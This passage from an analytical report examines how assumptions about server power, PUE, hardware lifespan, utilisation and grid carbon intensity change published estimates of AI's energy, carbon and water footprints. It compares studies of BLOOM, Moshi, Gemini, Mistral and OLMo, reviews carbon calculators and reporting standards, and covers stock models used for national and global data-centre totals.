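Keeping the servers for six years instead of four cuts the estimate by about 35 tonnes in every row. That is a ninth of the total in France but 1.7% in the United States, where a small error in PUE would change the estimate more. Lowering the PUE from 1.25 to 1.10 cuts the estimate by the same amount as the longer lifespan when the grid emits about 56 g/kWh, and by more on dirtier grids.

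An analyst with limited time should therefore look up the carbon intensity first. For a data centre on the average US grid, they should then check how much power the servers draw. For a company that reports almost no operational emissions, they should spend most of their effort on lifespan, allocation rate and the parts list.

Even for a single country, studies can use very different figures for the carbon intensity of electricity. Falk and colleagues put the operational emissions from training BLOOM at 38.9 tonnes, while Luccioni and colleagues had put them at 24.7 tonnes for the same training run. The main reason was the figure for French electricity, which was 90 g/kWh in the database Falk and colleagues used and 57 g/kWh in the earlier study. They think the lower figure leaves out power-line losses and electricity imports and exports.

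Lees-Perasso and colleagues used the 2021 French power mix, and their results imply 108 g/kWh. Using that value instead of 41 g/kWh would raise the Moshi total from 319 to about 670 tonnes. The total would be 576 tonnes with 90 g/kWh and 403 tonnes with 57 g/kWh. Part of the spread is real, since France's power mix differs from year to year, and the 2024 value suits Moshi better than one from 2021. But the 57 and 90 g/kWh values are for the same training run and differ because of method. That difference changes the total by more than any of the PUE or lifespan tests.

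### Combining the favourable and unfavourable ends

López-Rauhut and colleagues tested the operational and embodied inputs in separate tables. Combining the extremes of the two tables gives a wider range for total emissions. The favourable and unfavourable cases below are calculated from those extremes and do not appear in the paper.

| | Favourable end | Baseline | Unfavourable end |
|---|---|---|---|
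| PUE | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| GPU power fraction | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Lifespan | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Allocation rate | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Total, France | 184 t | 319 t | 457 t |
| Total, United States | 1,330 t | 2,110 t | 2,530 t |

The French total can fall by 42% or rise by 43%. The American total can fall by 37% but rise by only 20%, because the baseline power fraction is already close to its maximum and the embodied part is too small to add much. The highest French estimate is still only about a third of the lowest American one, so the uncertainty about the hardware doesn't change which country has lower emissions.

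Each end of the range requires four inputs to be extreme in the same direction. If each input independently had a one-in-ten chance of being that extreme, all four would be so in one case in 10,000. The favourable end requires every GPU to deliver 47,304 hours of assigned work over its life, compared with 21,024 in the baseline. At the unfavourable end, the owner scraps each GPU after three years and only 10,512 hours of assigned work, so the GPU has been unassigned for most of that time. An owner with so much spare capacity would have little reason to replace the hardware that early, unless newer chips had made it uneconomic.

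### Tests on the A100

Falk and colleagues tested three assumptions for the A100 card alone. They varied its power from 300 to 500 W (reference 400 W), its lifespan from one to four years (reference three years), and its utilisation from 50% to 85% (reference 100%). For indicators that depend mainly on electricity, including climate change, changing the power moved the results to between 75% and 125% of the reference result.

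The next table shows how changing the assumptions affects the estimated climate impact of their two models. The effects are calculated from their equations and from electricity's share of the total, which is 86.9% for BLOOM in France and 96.8% for GPT-4 in Iowa.

| Assumption changed | BLOOM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power of 300 W | −22% | −24% |
| Power of 500 W | +22% | +24% |
| Lifespan of 1 year | +26% | +6% |
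| Lifespan of 4 years | −3% | −1% |
| Utilisation of 85% | +6% | +4% |
| Utilisation of 50% | +32% | +24% |

Manufacturing has a smaller share here than in the Moshi project because Falk and colleagues include only the GPU card. They leave out the server's memory, drives and power supplies, and the electricity those parts use. Percentages from a study of a card therefore don't apply to a complete server.

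The low end of the power test also mixes two products. Falk and colleagues chose 300 W because they give that rating for the version of the A100 that fits a standard slot. Lees-Perasso and colleagues give 250 W for the version they studied and point out that this card does less computing at its lower power. A model trained on it would need more GPU-hours, so the test overstates the saving for a whole training run.

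A one-year lifespan roughly triples the result for cancer-related toxicity, almost all of which comes from manufacturing. It also almost triples the ionising radiation result for GPT-4 in Iowa, which means that making the card causes nearly all of it. Falk and colleagues link this to mining the copper in the heatsink, because the ore can contain radioactive material. For BLOOM in France, with the same card, electricity accounts for at least 96% of ionising radiation because of the grid's nuclear power, so lifespan hardly matters.

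Lees-Perasso and colleagues tested location, lifespan and utilisation but not power. Their reference case is an A100 that runs inference in France for three years at 100% utilisation and draws an average of 125 W.

| Case | CO2e per GPU-hour | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 18.9 g | none |
| Lifespan of 1 year | 29.7 g | +57% |
| Lifespan of 4 years | 17.5 g | −7% |
| Utilisation of 50% | 24.3 g | +29% |
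| United States | 74 g | +290% |
| China | 108 g | +470% |

The low power draw makes lifespan look more important than it would for training. At 125 W, the embodied part is 28% of the total in the reference case. For a training card at 400 W, the same embodied part is only 11% of the total, so cutting the lifespan to one year would add about 22% instead of 57%.

Moving the card to the United States or China barely changes mineral depletion and lowers ionising radiation. However, the US figure for electricity's contribution to freshwater ecotoxicity looks wrong. The table lists it as 0.00277 units, compared with 545 in France and 6,110 in China. The same digits appear in the column for freshwater eutrophication, so this is probably a copying error. The US total for ecotoxicity therefore leaves out almost all of electricity's effect.

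### Idle energy in the utilisation tests

In Lees-Perasso and colleagues' test, halving utilisation doubles the embodied impact of each useful hour from 5.4 to 10.8 g, while the impact of electricity stays at 13.5 g. The electricity figure can be right only if the owner switches the card off whenever nobody is using it, or if someone else accounts for the idle electricity.

At the grid intensity that their results imply, an idle hour at 85 W causes about 9 g of CO2e. Adding one such hour to each useful hour raises the result from 24.3 g to about 33.5 g, or from 29% to 77% above the reference. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because the 125 W figure comes from two weeks of readings on GPUs serving BLOOM and probably already includes idle time between requests.

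The training results assume 100% utilisation, although the methods chapter gives 65%. At 65%, the total would rise from 48.6 to 51.5 g per GPU-hour. Including idle electricity would raise it to about 56.5 g, which is 16% higher than the published result.

A utilisation test that includes idle power, as Falk and colleagues' does, affects both parts of the footprint. The share rule still works, but the analyst has to enter a change for each part.

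Including idle power raises estimated emissions most on carbon-intensive grids. The next table shows how much a GPU-hour's emissions rise when the allocation rate falls from 60% to 40%, based on the H100 server's measured power.

| | Idle electricity left out | Idle electricity included |
|---|---|---|
| France | +18% | +28% |
| United States | +3% | +19% |

On the US grid, the allocation rate is one of the most important inputs if unassigned servers stay switched on, and most of its effect comes from the electricity they use while idle rather than from manufacturing. An analyst who leaves out that electricity would conclude that the rate is almost irrelevant.

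### What separate tests miss

Changing one input at a time shows which inputs most affect the total. It doesn't show how likely a given total is, and it can mislead when the inputs affect one another.

Some of the interaction between assumptions comes from the formula. Shortening the lifespan to three years adds 11% to Moshi's emissions, and lowering the allocation rate to 40% adds 17%. Making both changes adds 33%, more than the 28% sum of the separate increases, because the formula divides by both lifespan and allocation rate. López-Rauhut and colleagues' tables capture this effect because they vary lifespan together with allocation rate, and PUE together with power fraction.

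Physical and economic links between inputs are harder to include. Falk and colleagues say their three inputs "are not independent", since heavy use may shorten a GPU's life. They add that low average utilisation may not protect the hardware, because training still pushes GPUs to their thermal limits whenever it runs.

To see how much such links can matter, suppose that each of the four inputs is equally likely to take its favourable, baseline or unfavourable value from the combined table, independently of the others. That gives 81 possible totals for Moshi in France. They still range from 184 to 457 tonnes, but 73 of them lie between about 221 and 405.

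If heavy use shortens life, so that GPUs last three years at 90% allocation, four at 60% and six at 40%, the embodied part hardly changes, because a GPU is allocated for nearly the same number of hours over its life in all three cases. The range of totals narrows to 231 to 353 tonnes. If strong demand instead keeps GPUs busy and in service for longer, so that they last six years at 90% allocation and three at 40%, the range is again 184 to 457 tonnes, and each extreme is three times as likely as with independent inputs. Both links are plausible, and no public data show which is stronger.

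In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws a value from each, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting distribution of totals can be used to find, for example, a range that contains 90% of them. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses 10,000 draws to estimate the energy of one request to a language model. Each draw combines an answer length, a server power and a PUE, with 90% of the PUE values between 1.05 and 1.40. The main simulation treats server power and processing speed as independent, although they are correlated, but a version that links them gave similar results.

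*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) simulates the electricity that institutions use for AI requests and compares the influence of different assumptions. The paper states that these comparisons do not measure the combined effects of several inputs. It also has to treat rare, very demanding requests separately, because a few of them can raise the average considerably and an ordinary sample may contain too few.

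That simulation also separates random variation between requests from uncertainty about the average. Random variation tends to cancel out over millions of requests, but an error in the average does not. Similarly, differences in power draw between runs largely cancel out over Moshi's 3.26 million GPU-hours, but if the assumed server power is 15% too high, the energy estimate is too high for every hour.

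A simulation is also only as reliable as the distributions the analyst chooses. Operators publish enough PUE values to support a reasonable range. No comparable evidence exists for allocation rates in commercial AI clusters, so a simulation would turn a guess about their range into a precise-looking probability. Newkirk and colleagues call for future studies of training to publish power readings over time for whole servers or clusters, together with GPU utilisation. These records would show how strongly power and utilisation are correlated, which analysts now have to assume.

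## What published footprints of models and prompts assume

Companies and researchers usually publish a footprint as a single number, such as the energy used by one chatbot prompt. That number depends on the same choices about servers, utilisation, lifespan and PUE as the running example, but readers seldom see those choices. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that two benchmarks of the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, put one prompt at about 0.28 Wh and 1.7 Wh. Some benchmarks make the GPU answer one request at a time, while others group requests as a commercial service would.

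### Google's median Gemini prompt

Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured energy use at the power supplies of the production machines behind the Gemini assistant, including those running supporting models that rank and route prompts, and divided it by the number of prompts. They estimated that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh.

| Part | Energy per prompt | Running total |
|---|---|---|
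| Active accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and memory in the host | 0.06 Wh | 0.20 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 0.22 Wh |
| Data-centre overhead (PUE) | 0.02 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

Counting only the active accelerators would miss 42% of the electricity. The researchers also calculated a figure of 0.10 Wh to imitate a typical benchmark, covering only the accelerators in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Choosing these sites, where the accelerators are probably busier, explains 0.04 Wh of the difference between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh. Leaving out everything except the accelerators explains the other 0.10 Wh.

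In Google's estimate, idle machines use about 10% of the energy, near the low end of the 7–65% range in Lei and colleagues' replays. The share may be low partly because Google moves models between machines as demand changes, though the two studies also define idling differently.

To calculate the "median" of 0.24 Wh, the researchers ranked Gemini's models by average energy per prompt, found the model that handles the middle prompt in that ranking, and reported that model's average rather than the energy of an individual prompt. They avoided the mean because a few long or inefficiently served prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. The mean is therefore probably higher than 0.24 Wh, and an analyst would need it to estimate Gemini's total electricity use.

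The result also goes out of date quickly. Energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025, mostly because of changes to the models, while fuller use of the machines contributed a factor of 1.4. The May 2025 value is therefore little help in estimating the energy use of the models that Google runs in late 2026.

### Emissions and water per prompt

Elsworth and colleagues put emissions at 0.03 g of CO2e per prompt, with about 0.023 g from electricity and 0.010 g mostly from manufacturing. The electricity figure uses a market-based emission factor of 94 g/kWh. Using Google's location-based average for the same year, 345 g/kWh, would raise the total to about 0.093 g, nearly three times as much, and reduce manufacturing's share from 30% to 11%.

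The paper's manufacturing estimate takes the emissions of the accelerators, processors and memory from Schneider and colleagues and divides each period's share by the number of prompts. The paper doesn't state a lifespan, but Schneider and colleagues' totals cover six years. If the same lifespan applies here, shortening it to four years would raise the manufacturing part to 0.015 g and the market-based total by about 15%.

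For the narrow boundary, the paper's text gives 0.01 g of CO2e and 0.15 mL of water, but a table gives 0.02 g and 0.12 mL. Google's conversion factors support the table's figures.

With the full boundary, a prompt consumes 0.26 mL of water, based on Google's 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Google consumes about 80% of the water it withdraws, so it withdraws roughly 1.4 litres per kilowatt-hour. AWS's published 0.12 litres counts withdrawals, so the gap between the two companies' withdrawals is wider than the gap between their published figures. The 0.26 mL excludes the water that power plants consume. On the US grid in the running example, they consume a little over 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, which would add about 0.5 mL and roughly triple the total.

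### Mistral's life cycle assessment

The French AI company Mistral worked with ADEME and the consultancy Carbone 4 to assess its model Mistral Large 2, and published the assessment in July 2025. Elsworth and colleagues cite the assessment's figures of 1.14 g of CO2e and 45 mL of water for a typical answer of 400 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

Mistral's figures are about 35 times Google's for emissions per prompt and 170 times for water, but the two companies measured different things. Using location-based electricity emissions for Google would reduce the emissions ratio to about 12, and adding power-plant water to Google's figure would reduce the water ratio to about 60. The models and answer lengths also differ, so the remaining gaps do not show which company runs its servers more efficiently.

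Mistral's total was 20,400 tonnes of CO2e over 18 months, according to Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026). The total includes the early design of the model, network traffic and users' devices. Mistral did not separate training from inference, so outsiders cannot test how the total depends on the number of answers.

### Three boundaries for the OLMo models

The Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, widened the boundary of its footprint estimates over three successive reports on its OLMo language models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) estimated emissions by multiplying the GPUs' electricity use by PUE and carbon intensity. It reported 391 MWh for the main training of two models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) added hardware manufacturing and the experiments that preceded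 training, and estimated 493 tonnes of CO2e for a larger set of models. For electricity, they still counted only the GPUs' use, and they called the result a lower bound.

For the newer Olmo 3 models, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) multiplied measured GPU power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment. Applying that factor to the 2025 study would raise its total from 493 to about 840 tonnes, so omitting this equipment affected the total more than any plausible error in PUE would.

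The factor of 1.74 looks reasonable for busy GPUs but is too low for GPUs that are mostly idle. The factor would be about 1.67 if each GPU drew 600 W, the rest of the server drew 2.4 kW, as in the Brookhaven server, and the cluster overhead were 1.11. When idle, the Brookhaven server draws 1.86 kW, more than three times what its GPUs draw.

In the reinforcement learning part of Olmo 3's training, some GPUs generated long answers while others used the results to adjust the model. The GPUs generating answers drew about 600 W each, but those adjusting the model drew only 130–220 W because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for answers.

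| Part of Olmo 3's development | GPU-hours | CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | 647 t |
| Experiments and failed runs | 6.85 million | 2,757 t |
| Generating training data | 4.87 million | 675 t |
| Manufacturing | | 172 t |
| Total | 13.2 million | 4,251 t |

Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the GPU-hours, not counting data generation. Morrison and colleagues report energy separately for final and earlier runs, so their figures, unlike the Moshi study's, can be used to check whether both draw equal power. They imply 1.31 kWh per GPU-hour for final runs and 1.21 kWh for the rest, so assuming equal power would cause only a small error here. The 1.31 kWh is also close to the 1.35 kWh in the running example with measured power.

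The manufacturing figure is less reliable. Both studies use 13 g of CO2e per GPU-hour, compared with 32 g in the running example. They took the BLOOM study's figure of 3,700 kg for an eight-GPU server and divided it among the eight GPUs and all the hours in four years, which implies an allocation rate of 100%. Morrison and colleagues wrote in 2026 that GPU makers do not disclose manufacturing impacts, although Nvidia had published a footprint for its H100 board in 2025.

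The data generation ran on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee with AMD chips, but the published 675 tonnes is exactly the figure produced by the PUE, server multiplier and carbon intensity of the institute's cluster in Texas. The manufacturing total also counts each half of an AMD chip at the full 13 g per hour that the researchers assigned to an H100.

### The Carbon Trust's estimate for AI video

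Carbon Trust, a UK climate consultancy, had no measurements from the companies that sell AI video, so it started from a published formula for the energy use of a small open video model. For an eight-second clip at 720p, the formula gives 381 Wh for the GPUs. Accounting for other computing equipment and a PUE of 1.1 brings the total to 494 Wh.

These figures imply that the other equipment adds 18% to the GPUs' energy. In Google's measurements, the host alone adds 43%, and the Olmo 3 study adds 74% for the server and other equipment. With a 74% addition, the clip would take about 730 Wh, almost 50% more.

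The emissions Carbon Trust lists are too low for the stated energy. At its US carbon intensity of 410 g/kWh, 494 Wh comes to 25 g per second of video, but the appendix gives 17 g. The listed value for 1080p video is also about a third too low.

Carbon Trust then adds training emissions equal to 10%, 50% or 100% of inference emissions, because nobody has published training emissions for such models. It sets manufacturing at 5% of the total on the US grid and 25% in France. The running example gives similar shares with Carbon Trust's carbon intensities, so this shortcut makes little difference to the estimate.

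The assumed energy per clip can matter far more. A 2025 Coca-Cola advertisement used 70,000 generated clips. One published estimate assumed about 1,000 Wh per clip and put the advertisement's emissions at 27 tonnes, while Carbon Trust assumed 90 Wh and got 2.6 tonnes.

### The assumptions side by side

| Source | Server and power | Utilisation | Lifespan | PUE | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
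| Elsworth and colleagues | Google's machines, metered at the power supply | Measured, including idle machines | Not stated | About 1.1 | Training, storage, outside networks, users' devices |
| Morrison and colleagues, 2025 | 8-GPU H100 servers, measured GPU power only | 100% allocation implied | 4 years | 1.12 or 1.20 | Electricity for the rest of the server |
| Morrison and colleagues, 2026 | 8-GPU H100 servers, measured GPU power × 1.74 | 100% allocation implied | 4 years | 1.20 | Use of the finished models |
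| Carbon Trust | No particular server, GPU energy from a formula | No separate idle allowance | None, manufacturing set as a percentage | 1.10 | Users' devices, storage and delivery of the video |

These studies differ little in PUE, but much more in how they treat the server around the accelerators and which activities they include.

Tables that compare models often don't show such differences. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT*, reproduce one that lists 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3 and 433 MWh for BLOOM, with PUE in another column. The GPT-3 figure already includes PUE, since multiplying it by the listed carbon intensity gives the 552 tonnes that the table reports after overhead. According to Carbon Trust, the GPT-3 figure also covers processors, memory and fans, while BLOOM's covers only GPUs. Comparing the two energy figures therefore exaggerates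 the difference between the models.

### Carbon calculators and their defaults

Researchers without their own measurements often use a free calculator. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) compared 14 of them. Some use the hardware's rated power, others read sensors in the processors and GPUs, and a few combine the two. Only LLMCarbon and EcoLogits include hardware manufacturing.

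| Tool | Power | Default PUE |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulator | Rated power at full load | None |
| Eco2AI | GPU sensors | 1.00 |
| Perun | Sensors | 1.05 |
| LLMCarbon | Model based on hardware efficiency | 1.09–1.12 |
| EcoLogits | Model | 1.20 |
| CarbonTracker | Sensors | 1.58 |
| Green Algorithms | Rated power, at full load unless the user changes it | 1.67 |
| CodeCarbon | Sensors, with half load as a fallback | Cloud services only |

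CodeCarbon assumes half load only when it has to use a default power rating, so it does not generally halve a GPU's power.

The next table shows how much such defaults matter for a job that runs on eight H100s for 1,000 hours, or 8,000 GPU-hours. It uses the GPUs' rated power of 700 W each and a carbon intensity of 475 g/kWh, the world average that Green Algorithms uses by default.

| Assumptions | Electricity | CO2e |
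|---|---|---|
| Half load, PUE 1.00 | 2,800 kWh | 1.3 t |
| Full load, PUE 1.20 | 6,720 kWh | 3.2 t |
| Full load, PUE 1.67 | 9,352 kWh | 4.4 t |

The highest result is 3.3 times the lowest. The first row pairs CodeCarbon's fallback with Eco2AI's PUE to show the effect of the assumptions. In practice, both tools would read the GPUs' sensors if possible.

All three results are below the running example's 10,800 kWh, which is based on measured server power, because they leave out the rest of the server and the cluster. The last row comes closest only because its high PUE partly makes up for the missing equipment. Correcting the PUE to 1.20 without adding that equipment would make the estimate less accurate.

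Other defaults can widen the spread. Experiment Impact Tracker uses 301 g/kWh, which would lower the first result to 0.8 tonnes. If the job ran in France and the user left the world average in place, the calculator's carbon intensity would be more than 11 times too high. If the user doesn't specify a GPU model, Green Algorithms also assumes 200 W, less than a third of an H100's rating. For memory, it assumes 0.37 W per gigabyte, or about 760 W for the 2,048 GB in a DGX H100, which is six times the Moshi study's figure.

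### Stages missing from the research

Calculators count only the jobs that users give them, and most research is similarly narrow. *From Cradle to Cloud* sorted its 61 works by the stages each one examined in substance.

| Stage | Works |
|---|---|
| Deployment and inference | 36 |
| Training | 31 |
| Data-centre infrastructure | 25 |
| Hardware manufacturing | 20 |
| Experiments before training | 8 |
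| Disposal | 8 |
| Creating and preparing data | 5 |
| Adapting a model after its main training | 0 |

Some of the neglected stages are large. In the Olmo 3 project, experiments and failed runs caused 65% of the emissions and data generation 16%. The final runs to adapt the larger reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, used 98 MWh, compared with 5.7 MWh for the ordinary version. Final adaptation runs made up only about 6% of the electricity for all final training, but that figure excludes earlier attempts, which took more than 91% of the computing at each adaptation stage.

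*From Cradle to Cloud* also found that most studies rely on rough proxies. Authors typically multiply GPU-hours by rated power and the grid's average carbon intensity, and many do not report the GPU-hours or the exact chip. Some use the average US carbon intensity to avoid revealing where a data centre is. Authors commonly assume a PUE of 1.5 to 1.8, which would overstate electricity use by 38–65% for a site at Google's average of 1.09.

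### What the standards ask for

The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, has published a Software Carbon Intensity specification for AI. Mistral followed a French specification, AFNOR Spec 2314. The table is based on Carbon Trust's comparison of the two.

| Item | Software Carbon Intensity for AI | AFNOR Spec 2314 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for processors, memory, storage and network | Included | Included |
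| Idle capacity | Included | Not specified |
| Electricity for cooling and other overhead | Included | Included |
| Manufacturing of computing hardware | Included | Included |
| Construction of the building | Optional | Optional |
| Manufacturing of cooling and power equipment | Not specified | Optional |
| End of life | Included | Included |

The specifications differ more in the unit they use to report a footprint. The French one covers a year of service for a stated number of queries. The Green Software Foundation's specification has separate scores for providers and consumers. The provider's score covers development and can be stated per token or per unit of computing. The consumer's score covers use, for example per image, and omits training. A prompt can therefore have a smaller footprint under the consumer score than under the method Carbon Trust recommends, which spreads training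 over all prompts.

The International Telecommunication Union has a general recommendation, L.1410, for life cycle assessments of digital technology. By June 2026 it had also released L.1801, a set of guidelines specifically for AI.

Studies that agree on what to include can still use different values. Carbon Trust mentions a GPU life of two to five years as an illustration, which in the running example gives 65 g to 26 g of manufacturing emissions per GPU-hour. It therefore wants the industry to agree on product category rules, which fix the method for one type of product in more detail. The method can change a result greatly, as *Beyond counting carbon* found when it reworked a published case study to follow the principles common to most frameworks.

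Carbon Trust also asks developers to state which values they measured, which they estimated and what they left out. It wants every report to include location-based emissions, with market-based figures optional. Google's prompt figure doesn't meet this requirement because it is market-based, but the paper includes the location-based factor readers need to convert it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide information on energy consumption, but not on the manufacturing or lifespan of the hardware.

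### Why companies withhold data

Carbon Trust asked all the leading developers of AI video models for data or methods and received no substantive reply. It suggests several reasons. Because there is no agreed method, a company that counts everything may look worse than a competitor that counts only GPUs. Journalists may take a figure out of context, and a developer that rents its servers may lack energy data from the data centre.

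Critics respond that users have worse information when companies disclose nothing. Carbon Trust cites an analysis of May 2025 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It found that models with no environmental disclosure accounted for 84% of usage, and those with direct disclosure for 2%.

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he did not say what the figure included. If it covers only the accelerators, applying Google's ratio of total energy to accelerator energy would raise it to about 0.58 Wh. Rottenberg and colleagues note that critics also object to technology companies' use of market-based accounting.

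Companies have some reason to fear unfair comparisons, as the GPT-3 and BLOOM figures show, but they can reduce the risk by publishing a breakdown like Google's. Getting data from a landlord is difficult but possible. The Allen Institute for AI rents its Texas cluster, and Morrison and colleagues obtained the PUE and carbon intensity from the hosting company and its electricity supplier.

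## From one server to national and global totals

An estimate for one model starts with GPU-hours, while a national or global estimate starts with the number of machines in use, which nobody outside the companies can count. Analysts estimate that number from server sales, chip production or the size of data centres, and their choice determines which assumptions matter most.

### The stock model

The most common method treats the servers in use as a stock that grows with purchases and shrinks with retirements. An analyst adds up all the servers shipped during the last *L* years, where *L* is the assumed lifespan, and then calculates:

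Electricity per year = stock × average server power × cluster overhead × PUE × 8,760 hours

The average power has to include idle time. At an allocation rate of 60%, the H100 server in the running example draws an average of 5.4 kW. Cluster and data-centre overheads raise this to 7.5 kW, or about 66 MWh a year.

Suppose a country buys 100,000 of these servers every year. If they last four years, 400,000 are in use and consume 26 TWh a year. If they last six years, 600,000 are in use and consume 40 TWh. The longer life raises the servers' total electricity use by half, but reduces the embodied impact of each GPU-hour from 32 g to 22 g of CO2e. The assumed lifespan does not affect the electricity use of a single project such as Moshi.

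However, sales of AI servers are growing, which weakens this effect because most of the machines in use are new. Each row of the next table assumes 100,000 shipments in the latest year but a different growth rate in the years before.

| Yearly growth in shipments | Stock, 4-year life | Stock, 6-year life | Extra electricity with the longer life | Share of the 6-year stock bought in the last two years |
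|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | 600,000 | +50% | 33% |
| 20% | 311,000 | 399,000 | +28% | 46% |
| 50% | 241,000 | 274,000 | +14% | 61% |
| 100% | 188,000 | 197,000 | +5% | 76% |

When shipments double every year, servers in their fifth and sixth years make up only 5% of the stock. They also tend to have lower power ratings than new ones, so they use an even smaller share of the electricity. If sales level off, the lifespan assumption regains its full effect within a few years.

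The model above gives every server the same power and embodied impact, but both change from one generation to the next. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) includes efficiency gains and rising embodied carbon as servers are replaced. In one of its cases, a data centre with 21,000 servers emits 21,500 tonnes of CO2e in its first year but averages only 8,200 tonnes a year over 20 years. Multiplying the first year by 20 would overstate the total by a factor of 2.6. The lower average suits a centre whose workload stays roughly constant, but AI companies have so far not kept their workloads constant as hardware has become more efficient.

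### Estimates from server sales

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, published in December 2024, was the main reference for US data centres. It estimated that they used 176 TWh in 2023 and projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's approach as a stock model. The laboratory took the number of installed servers from sales data collected by the market research firm IDC, then applied server utilisation and PUE. Its figures cover all data centres, including those that do little AI work.

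The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres worldwide used about 415 TWh in 2024. According to Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*, the IEA's *Energy and AI* report projected growth of around 90 TWh a year to 2030, which implies about 950 TWh in that year. The report projected slower growth after that, to 1,193 TWh in 2035.

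The agency's 2026 follow-up, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh), considers whether recent market trends call for a different outlook. It also examines physical bottlenecks, which limit how many servers enter the stock; efficiency improvements, which reduce the electricity needed for a given amount of computing; and on-site power generation, which changes the carbon intensity of that electricity.

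Xiao and colleagues regard the earlier reports by the laboratory and the IEA as important benchmarks, but point out that both are hard to reproduce because they rely on confidential commercial data.

### Estimates from chip production

Xiao and colleagues estimated the number of leading AI servers from a bottleneck in chip manufacturing instead of from sales data. Leading AI accelerators require an advanced packaging process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), and TSMC controls nearly all of the world's capacity for it. The researchers multiplied that capacity by the share that goes to leading AI servers and by the number of chips per wafer, then divided by eight GPUs per server. The share was 54.3% in 2025, and they held it constant after that. They assumed that 53% of the servers go to the United States and that each lasts four years.

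They then estimated the power each server draws:

Server power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation

A server draws 23% of its rated power when idle and 88% at maximum. Overall utilisation is the share of GPUs that are active multiplied by the utilisation of those active GPUs. For training, 90% of GPUs are active at 80% utilisation, which gives 72% overall. For inference, 50% are active at 50% utilisation, which gives 25%. With 30% of computing capacity used for training, average overall utilisation is 39%, and the average server draws about 48% of its rated power.

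These values are somewhat high for an H100. The Brookhaven server drew 18% of its rating when idle and 83% in the stress test. Using those percentages would lower the estimated electricity use by about 10%.

For an average year between 2024 and 2030, US AI servers use 147 TWh in the lowest scenario, 174 TWh in the middle one and 245 TWh in the highest. These totals include data-centre overhead equivalent to a PUE of about 1.12. Emissions range from 24 to 44 million tonnes of CO2e a year, excluding manufacturing.

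Xiao and colleagues also changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low, base and high values | Effect on electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of servers in the United States | 30%, 53%, 70% | −43% to +32% |
| Share of packaging capacity for leading AI servers | 40%, 54.3%, 70% | −23% to +26% |
| Idle power as a share of rating | 0%, 23%, 40% | −25% to +19% |
| Lifespan | 3, 4, 5 years | −16% to +10% |
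| Maximum power as a share of rating | 70%, 88%, 100% | −15% to +10% |
| Share of capacity used for training | 10%, 30%, 50% | −11% to +11% |

The two most influential inputs determine how many servers the country has, and neither appears in the footprint of a single model. The best and worst PUE values change electricity use by only about 7%. The lifespan results also reflect growth in shipments. If shipments were constant, changing the lifespan by one year would move the total by 25% in either direction. The smaller changes in the results match what the simple stock model would give if shipments grew by 30–40% a year.

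*The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (Alex de Vries-Gao, 2026) also uses chip-production capacity to estimate the footprint of AI systems worldwide. Its estimates for 2025 are 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of CO2 and 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres of water. For both carbon and water, the highest value is about 2.45 times the lowest, so the ranges seem to reflect uncertainty about electricity use alone, with one fixed rate for converting electricity to carbon and another for water. Uncertainty about where the servers are, and about the grids that supply them, would widen them.

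Production figures also don't show when a chip goes into use. A finished accelerator may wait months for a building or a grid connection, and counting it from the day it leaves the factory would then overestimate that year's electricity use. Starting from data centres avoids this problem. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), for example, combines the locations of AI data centres with local grid emissions and each site's own power generation.

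### Power capacity and energy use

Companies and journalists usually describe data centres by their power capacity, in megawatts or gigawatts. Capacity is the most power a site can draw at any moment. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in kilowatt-hours or terawatt-hours. A site that drew 1 GW continuously for a year would use 8.76 TWh.

Real data centres draw less power than their capacity. Engineers leave spare capacity for growth and faults, and they size the cooling for the hottest days. Servers rarely reach their rated power, and some are idle or have not yet arrived. The load factor is the ratio of average power draw to capacity.

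Guidi and colleagues based their whole estimate on capacity. They obtained a commercial list of 675 US "hyperscale" data centres, checked the buildings against satellite images and maps, and kept the 403 with usable floor areas. They had to predict the capacity of six of these from floor area, climate and grid region. The average capacity was 39.9 MW, so the 403 sites could draw about 16.1 GW in total.

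| Load factor | Electricity, May 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|
| 48% | 68 TWh |
| 58% (central case) | 82 TWh |
| 66.3% | 93 TWh |
| 70% | 99 TWh |
| 100% (constant full load) | 141 TWh |

The last row is not one of their scenarios. It shows that treating capacity as constant load would overstate the central estimate by 72%.

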